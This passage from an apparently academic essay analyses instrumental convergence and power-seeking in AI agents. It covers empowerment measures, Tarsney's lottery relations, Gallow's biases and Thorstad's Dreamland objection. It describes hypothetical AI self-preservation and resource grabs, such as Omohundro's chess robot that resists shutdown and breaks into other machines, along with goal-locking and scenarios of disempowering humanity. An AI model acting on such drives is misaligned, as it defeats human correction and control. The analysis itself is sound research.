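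The market example leads to the same conclusion. If the rival won't decide for another year, an incumbent that maximises POWER at γ = 1 puts off committing, because it can still reach every outcome. If the market has four uses, the incumbent commits at the last moment.

The corridor isn't a good test of deterrence, however. The AI gains by physically blocking the human agent, which works whatever the human agent expects the AI to do. The human agent could in principle respond to a visible commitment, since its policy depends on the state. But it learned that policy while the AI was moving at random, so it never learned to anticipate an AI with goals.

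### Empowerment with several agents

With several agents, the empowerment score depends on whose actions and whose future the channel connects. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups (2026)* gives each agent a channel from its own actions to its own future state and treats everyone else's actions as noise, which reduces the agent's control. This suits a crowd of moving bodies that get in one another's way, but it is poorly suited to deterrence. The rival stays out because of what the incumbent did, and a measure that treats the rival's decision as noise leaves out that influence.

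*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* scores an action by how much more certain it makes the other agents' decisions. Suppose the rival is equally likely to enter or stay out, but is certain to stay out once it sees the commitment. The commitment then scores 1 bit. A public promise to share that made the rival certain to enter would also score 1 bit, so the measure can show that a commitment affected another agent's decision but not whether it discouraged or encouraged entry.

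An agent can also act on someone else's empowerment. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton introduced this idea for video game characters in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, so that a companion could behave sensibly in levels its designers hadn't foreseen. CORDIS's *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour* quotes Salge as saying that the companion is motivated to stay alive, to help the player, and to sustain the player's empowerment. A later version reversed the aim to create enemies that reduce the player's empowerment. Such a companion could have a reason to give up some of its own options if that benefited the player enough.

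### Commitments made to help someone

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build commitments into the measure itself. Their robot tries to increase the power of the people around it. A person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and the sum runs over their possible goals. They set ζ above 1 so that reliable control counts for more than chance. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone whose choice makes no difference to which of the two occurs, each with probability ½, has −1 bit.

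The robot can commit itself to a limited set of actions, and the state records every commitment it has made. The robot assumes that people are cautious and, when deciding what to do, expect the worst action its commitments still allow. Each commitment rules out some of those actions, so it can raise a person's estimate of what they can achieve but never lower it. The robot can work this out without knowing the person's goals.

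Suppose a robot serves tea when someone presses its left button and coffee when they press the right one, but the buttons have no labels. A cautious person expects the wrong drink from either button, so they press one at random and get what they want half the time. Their power is −1 bit. If the robot labels its buttons and commits to the labels, the person can get either drink for certain, and their power rises to 1 bit. The robot gives up the freedom to serve coffee from the left button, which could only count as a loss if it were maximising its own empowerment, but here it is maximising the person's power.

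A commitment can still do harm if it draws people away from a better option. Suppose one route gives a person what they want half the time, and on another the robot would always help them but hasn't promised to. If the robot's promise covers only the first route, a cautious person will choose it and succeed less often than if they had picked a route at random. The robot can avoid this mistake because it scores power by what it will actually do, not by what people fear it might do.

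Because the measure models how people actually choose, it can give a higher score to having fewer options. Suppose someone choosing between two drinks presses the right button only 60% of the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(0.36 + 0.36) = −0.47 bits. If one button were removed and the other always worked, their power would rise to 0 bits, even though they could no longer get one of the drinks. POWER would never score this change as a gain, because it assumes that people press the right button.

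Heitzig and Potham say they chose the assumption of caution to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. The robot's incentive to make promises is therefore partly a result of their design. In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they argue that commitment-making emerges from a single objective without a separate rule. People in this model can't observe the robot's policy, so they adapt to its past behaviour, which the state of the world can reflect. Heitzig and Potham support the argument with stylised situations and leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

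## Whether instrumental convergence predicts reversibility or leverage

An agent can also bind itself by making its own goals hard to change, even when there is nobody to reassure or deter. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom both expect most advanced AI systems to do this, whatever their goals, and also to keep themselves running, improve themselves and gather resources. Some of these aims preserve what an agent has and others extend what it can do, so it isn't obvious what instrumental convergence predicts when an agent faces an irreversible choice.

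### Two lists of aims

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines "drives" as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Goal-seeking systems have drives to model and improve themselves, to protect their utility functions (numerical statements of their goals), to avoid harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies this to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it resists shutdown. It also tries to break into other machines and steal resources that would help it play.

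Bostrom lists five aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Reversibility is on neither his list nor Omohundro's. Intelligence, technology and resources are all forms of leverage, and an agent often can't undo the steps it takes to get them. Omohundro points out that a change to a system's own software affects its entire future, and he expects systems to think carefully before making one. Bostrom's largest example of resource acquisition is a wave of self-replicating probes that spreads through space and builds infrastructure as it goes.

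Survival is different because it avoids an irreversible loss. But deleting one of a hundred identical copies of an agent closes off almost no options, and Bostrom notes that software agents able to copy themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular body.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue, as Thorstad does. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and might fail. Carlsmith (2022) similarly notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that starting a billion-dollar company makes little sense for most people, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In both examples, whether an agent pursues power depends on the drawbacks of getting it. Some people have suggested to Gallow that these drawbacks would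 be much smaller for a superintelligent agent than for people. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling its drawbacks small assumes something about its desires.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises the related difficulty that an agent may have several final goals, and a means that serves one need not serve them all. Irreversible moves often serve some goals but not others. For example, a villager who moves to the city has better career prospects but can no longer look after a parent at home.

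### Protecting a goal

An agent that wants paperclips but might later want stamps has a reason to prevent that change, because it expects its later self to make fewer paperclips. If it locks its goal permanently, it loses every future in which it makes stamps by choice. A count of reachable states would treat this as a loss of options, even though the agent has lost nothing by the standard of its present goal.

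Bostrom considers keeping goals unchanged more fundamental than survival for software agents, which can change bodies easily. But he and Omohundro both describe agents that would change their goals on purpose. An agent may drop parts of a complicated utility function that it will never use, because storing them takes more resources than they are worth. Some agents may have final goals about their own goals, such as becoming compassionate. An agent may also commit itself by making promise-keeping a final goal. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent adds a desire to retaliate, even when doing so harms itself, to its utility function and shows the change to a potential attacker. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction (2021)* imagines a more powerful AI kidnapping a paperclip maximiser and ordering it to adopt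 the goal of preserving ecosystems, in which case complying may be the best way for the maximiser to serve its old goal.

These exceptions concern what other agents can see or enforce. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues more generally that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals at all. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. This shows that the agent isn't irrational afterward. But abandoning the goal may itself be an act that the agent chooses while it still has the goal. If it compares acts by how well they serve that goal, it will usually have a reason not to abandon it.

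In Gallow's small model of such a choice, an agent called Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them and then certainly take a. Suppose Sia cares about both the prize and whether her desires change, and we know nothing else about her preferences. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, "keep and get a" and "keep and get b", while changing them gives her only "change and get a". If all three outcomes have independent random values, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one involves keeping her desires. Gallow finds this bias toward keeping desires in many simple decisions but doesn't claim that it holds in all of them.

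### Power as the number of options

Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". An agent that prefers some outcomes to others is more likely to find a good one if more are available. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and says that the mathematics of optimisation favours strategies that preserve flexibility over those that eliminate options. Its example is an AI system that manages a supply chain and keeps backup suppliers in case of disruption.

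Backup suppliers are useful because something may go wrong. In version A of the bridge example, nothing can go wrong, and for 8 goals in 11 a patient agent does best by giving up the camp. Carlsmith argues that an agent has reason to want options because one of them may be the outcome it prefers. This is also a reason to take that outcome once it is available.

Carlsmith cites an experiment that shows how agents can gain leverage by reducing what can happen. OpenAI trained teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek among blocks and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The rewards depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders still learned to lock ramps that were of no direct use to them, because the seekers could use the ramps to get over the hiders' defences.

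### Counting lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney states the convergence claim without the rewards and discount factors of the power-seeking theorems. His model is a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its choices, and may involve randomizing. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's options at any point are all the lotteries its strategies from there could produce.

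As with POWER at γ = 1, a choice can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A move that the agent can undo without loss leaves the set unchanged, so the agent's power differs between two branches only if at least one of them removes something from the set.

Tarsney then asks which branch a "random agent" would choose. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. The agent maximises expected utility and tosses a coin when two branches are equally good. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

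Four ways of comparing positions X and Y pass some of these tests.

| Relation | X has more power than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set | chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others | is at least as likely to choose X |
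| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's set | is more likely to choose X |

The simplest case is inclusion, where one choice keeps open every option that another does and adds at least one more. If X lets a traveller go to Paris or Rome and Y allows only Paris, a traveller who prefers Rome chooses X. One who prefers Paris is indifferent between X and Y and tosses a coin. If half of travellers prefer each city, X is chosen three times out of four. Agents don't always choose the larger set, because some have no use for the extra option.

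Interiority removes the ties. Suppose Y gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while X lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2 and leaves the other two at 1/4. X gives the agent a better chance of its favorite outcome, so every agent that isn't indifferent among the three prefers X. Such an agent will also take some risk to reach X. For example, an agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets an expected value of 1/2 from X and 1/3 from Y, so it would accept any risk below one in three of ending up with nothing to reach X.

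The permuted relations ignore which outcomes the agent can influence. They apply when an agent gives up one set of futures for a different and larger one, so they are the relations that matter for irreversible trades. They also give weaker results. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers the reverse. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra option does not make going down more likely than going up.

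Permuted interiority guarantees that the extra options matter to some agents. An agent that is almost indifferent between Y and its relabelled copy will prefer X, because X includes small improvements on the copy in every direction. These agents make a preference for X more common than a preference for Y. Others still choose Y because they strongly prefer the particular outcomes it makes likely.

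### Which aims count as power

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to recover several items on the lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the result of its never acting again. If it could get the same result by staying alive and idle, then the lotteries available to it if it survives include that one. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries either, since the agent can ignore what it learns. More money or computing power may improve an agent's chances whatever it wants, which is the idea behind interiority, though Tarsney concedes that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

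The argument about information assumes that nobody else responds to what the agent knows, but Gallow describes a case where somebody does. An analyst who is never wrong has studied Sia's program and predicted whether she will hand over one paperclip tomorrow. The analyst has already given her 100 paperclips if the prediction was that she would. If Sia learns the prediction first, she has no reason to hand anything over, so the analyst will have predicted that and given her nothing. If she gives up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant, she will hand over the one tomorrow and end up with 9. If she can instead bind herself today to hand it over whatever she learns, she ends up with 99. The ability to bind herself is therefore worth 90 paperclips to her, and information can leave her worse off even when it is free. Bostrom makes the general point in a footnote that the proof that information never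 has negative value assumes agents are not transparent to one another.

On the bridge map, the relations treat the two versions differently. Suppose the agent cares only about the room where it ends up. In version A, staying offers every lottery that crossing offers, plus the three camp rooms, so staying has more power by inclusion. An agent with a random goal is therefore more likely to stay, but only because of ties. For 3 goals in 11, it strictly prefers to stay. For the other 8, it can cross now or later with the same result, so it tosses a coin. It therefore stays with probability 3/11 + 4/11 = 7/11. If the agent dislikes delay even slightly, the ties disappear, and it crosses for 8 goals in 11.

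In version B, crossing and staying lead to different rooms, so inclusion can't compare them. Permuted inclusion ranks crossing higher, because the 8 far rooms include relabelled copies of the 3 in camp. Interiority and its permuted form rank neither action above the other. If an agent can guarantee an outcome, one of its lotteries is at the edge of the set of possible lotteries, so it can't be strictly inside any set of lotteries. Tarsney's strongest result therefore doesn't apply whenever both positions let the agent make an outcome certain.

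### Why no complete ranking works

Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices close off some possibilities and leave others open, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank them. Giving each position a number would make any two comparable, but Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking, numerical or otherwise, can be even weakly convergent.

The proof needs two positions. With four outcomes, they work like this:

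- "Exclude" lets the agent rule out one outcome. The other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- "Raise" lets the agent raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2. The other three each have a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. With "exclude" it rules out the bad outcome and gets 1. With "raise" it gets 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, because the bad outcome still has a 1/6 chance. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. It gets 1/3 with "exclude" and 1/2 with "raise".

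Now suppose the random agent is nearly always easy to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the one it dislikes. To satisfy Tarsney's second condition, the distribution must also allow every other kind of utility function, but these can share a probability of 1%. The utilities of the easy-to-please agents can also differ from the values above by up to 1/20, because this shrinks the gap of 1/6 between the two expected utilities by at most 1/10. At least 99% of agents therefore choose "exclude". If the distribution is instead made in the same way from agents that are hard to please, at least 99% choose "raise".

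A complete ranking must place "exclude" at least as high as "raise", or "raise" at least as high as "exclude". The second distribution contradicts one of these placements, and the first contradicts the other. A tie fails too, because it implies both placements.

The result applies to any measure that gives a position a single number without information about the agent's goals. Empowerment is 0.42 bits for "exclude" and 0.21 for "raise", so it ranks "exclude" higher, which is the wrong order for agents that are hard to please. Tarsney considers another measure, which averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. It is 31/48 for both positions. The average of optimal value over independent uniform utilities, as in POWER, is also the same for both, at 0.6. A different distribution of goals can break the tie in POWER, but then the answer comes from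 that distribution.

The two kinds of agent also differ at a one-way door. In version B, an agent that is content with every room but one has a good room on either side, so it has no reason to give up anything to cross. An agent that wants only one particular room will give up almost anything to cross if that room is on the far side, as it is for 8 of the 11 goals. Irreversible moves to gain leverage are therefore more typical of agents with demanding goals. Knowing only that agents have goals doesn't tell us how many have demanding ones.

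### Near-absolute power

Some positions are attractive to nearly every agent. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so every possible lottery is available to it and no other position can offer it more. Tarsney adds that almost absolute power is almost as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

For instance, suppose a third position lets the agent give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 97%, with 1% for each of the others. An agent that is hard to please gets 0.97, far more than the 1/2 from "raise". One that is easy to please gets 0.99. It would still choose "exclude", which gives it 1, but it would lose only 0.01 by taking the third position. The incompleteness result still holds when power is near-absolute, but the disagreements become very small.

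At this extreme, reversibility and leverage also coincide, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring back whatever it has destroyed, as long as outcomes describe only how things end up and not how they got there. An agent with less power usually has to give up some things to gain others. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can expect anything like absolute power and pursuing it rules out, for example, a quiet private life.

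One person can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow starts from the same kind of ignorance but describes outcomes in more detail. In what *Instrumental Divergence* calls a grand-world decision, each outcome includes the choice that led to it. "Milk after a detour for money" and "milk fetched directly" are then different outcomes, and Sia may value them differently. Sia's desires in the model are random and independent, with no outcome favoured on average.

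Most of Tarsney's results no longer apply under this assumption. If every outcome records the choice that led to it, two choices never share an outcome, so neither can lead to every outcome the other can. This rules out inclusion and interiority. It also rules out permuted interiority, because an agent that has made one choice can't influence outcomes that record the other. That leaves permuted inclusion, which is only weakly convergent.

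Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, and desires drawn from a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This is because the value to her of an uncertain act is an average over several outcomes, and an average is seldom extreme enough to make that act the best option. If one act has a certain result and two others each lead to either of two results with equal probability, Sia chooses the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%.

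A bias towards leaving less to chance could favour an irreversible move. Walking into a sealed room with known contents leaves nothing to chance, while staying outside may leave a lot. The bias also doesn't clearly favour the kinds of leverage on Bostrom's list, such as cognitive enhancement. Gallow notes that Sia can't predict what she will choose after enhancing herself, so doing it may leave more to chance than staying as she is.

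The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In "Take or Wait?", Sia sees a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait and lose it for good. With ten prizes of independent random value, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she waits on the first day 90% of the time. Waiting is therefore an irreversible move that keeps choices open, and she stops waiting when the prize she wants arrives. An agent that only wanted to have choices later would not take a prize until the last day.

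Gallow warns that having more choices later is also different from staying alive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. A random Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option at once. Playing may lead to many outcomes, such as "safe after one game" and "safe after two", and any of them might be the one she values most. Death is no worse on average than any other outcome, because Gallow assumes nothing about her desires.

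Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology, cognitive enhancement or survival. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources keeps them waiting. Power is useful by definition if it means the ability to pursue one's goals at no cost, but Gallow points out that cost-free birthday candles would be useful too. If power means having more options, those options can take longer to consider and can make others resentful. Removing humanity might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

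A critic objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action like those on Bostrom's list, which put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision, and that the results for sequential decisions cover later positions. Gallow is right about the scope of the proofs, but the critic's objection does apply to their assumption that outcomes are unrelated. An agent that wants milk probably cares very little whether it stopped for money on the way, except for the delay. Treating the trip with the stop and the trip without it as unrelated outcomes leaves out the advantage that money gives the agent.

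The bridge example shows how much this matters, even when the map stays the same. In version A, suppose each outcome records both the room and the day of crossing, the outcomes have independent values, and the agent has one more chance to cross after today. Staying leaves 3 camp outcomes and 8 far ones, while crossing today leaves 8 other far ones, so a random agent stays with probability 11/19, or 58%. With ten more chances to cross, the probability rises to 83/91, or 91%. If only the room matters and delay is slightly unpleasant, it is 27%.

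### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that even a true result about keeping options open would not show that AI systems will seize resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but their theorems concern larger sets of states. Someone would still have to show that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, or to stop people from closing them, and that it values those options enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the claim that many agents would go this far, to distinguish it from the weaker claim that they would pursue some power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that states seek power without destroying every competitor, since a state may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

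The first part of Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about taking resources, because the theorem doesn't start from the value of keeping options open.

In Thorstad's best-known example, a large network called "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model. Inside Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that entering is optimal for most reward functions.

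Suppose version B of the bridge map has an additional one-way door to a Dreamland of 89 rooms. With independent rewards and γ close to 1, the agent's best room is in Dreamland for 89% of goals, beyond the bridge for 8% and in camp for 3%. Entering Dreamland means permanently giving up the other 11 rooms. This is an irreversible move into a larger set of states, as the leverage reading predicts, but it leaves the agent with no influence over anything outside Dreamland.

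Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorems accept the result, designers could deal with the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If defenders instead reply that the agent would recognize these states as substantially similar and value them alike, they can no longer rely on counting states. The single shutdown state could equally be modeled as a large network of states, since a switched-off computer can gather dust in countless ways.

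The reply about similar states is plausible, but it also applies to the other doors. If we count Dreamland as one outcome, it is best for only 1 goal in 12, and crossing the bridge is best for 8 in 12. But the agent may care as little about differences among the far rooms as about differences among sheep. The far side then also counts as one outcome, which leaves five outcomes, three of them in camp, so the agent stays in camp for 3 goals in 5. We can't decide which rooms to merge without knowing what the agent cares about, and the count was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

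Omohundro's talk suggests another reply. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize the register that records its wins, it can raise the number without playing, but this doesn't help if its goal is to win real games. Similarly, Dreamland would tempt an agent that cares about its own internal states, but not one whose goal is in the outside world. This is a good reason to doubt that Dreamland would work as a safety measure. It is also a reason to doubt predictions based only on the number of states, since most of those states may be irrelevant to the agent's goal.

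Thorstad also assumes that Dreamland is harmless, by stipulating that nothing the agent does there affects anything outside. A real machine that counts sheep needs electricity, and someone could switch it off. Bostrom argues that an agent that cares about only one small region could still use resources from everywhere else to defend that region and calculate how best to use it. An engineer would have to prevent these outside effects as well as attract the agent to Dreamland.

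Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about an actual agent from facts about permutations of its goals. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped would prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most permutations favor a crime, but Thorstad is no more dangerous than before. Tarsney largely agrees about the limits of such results and doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

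### What a convergent agent does at the door

Bostrom's largest example fits both readings of convergence. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant regions are becoming permanently unreachable. An agent that sends no probes loses access to them, just as an agent that stays in camp loses the far rooms in version B. Sending probes therefore makes sense both for an agent that wants to keep its options and for one that wants leverage. Competition has a similar effect, because Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find that others have already secured all the accessible resources.

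A resource that doesn't deteriorate and that nobody else wants is a better test. An agent that valued reversibility would leave it alone, perhaps forever. Instrumental convergence doesn't generally support this behaviour, because a resource is useful for what the agent can do with it, and using it up is usually irreversible. Gallow's Sia waits for a prize and then takes it. The prospect of learning something can justify waiting longer, but not forever.

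The leverage reading does better here, but it depends on assumptions about the downsides of using resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32, and it would never stop if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. If the agent also cared slightly about leaving things as it found them, a few checks would be enough. The argument for unlimited acquisition therefore works only if the agent has no competing goals, which is a stronger assumption than that resources help with most goals.

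Bostrom also describes agents that would refuse leverage. A world government unsure of its stability might choose not to develop weapons of mass destruction, or technology that would make rebellion easier, because they would make the results of its collapse worse. It would be giving up leverage in order to avoid a loss it couldn't reverse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the government is to collapse and how much it needs the technology.

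The sea squirt gives up both reversibility and leverage. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. Once attached, it needs to process less information, so it digests part of its own brain. Bostrom mentions it as an example of an agent for which the drawbacks of intelligence outweigh the benefits.
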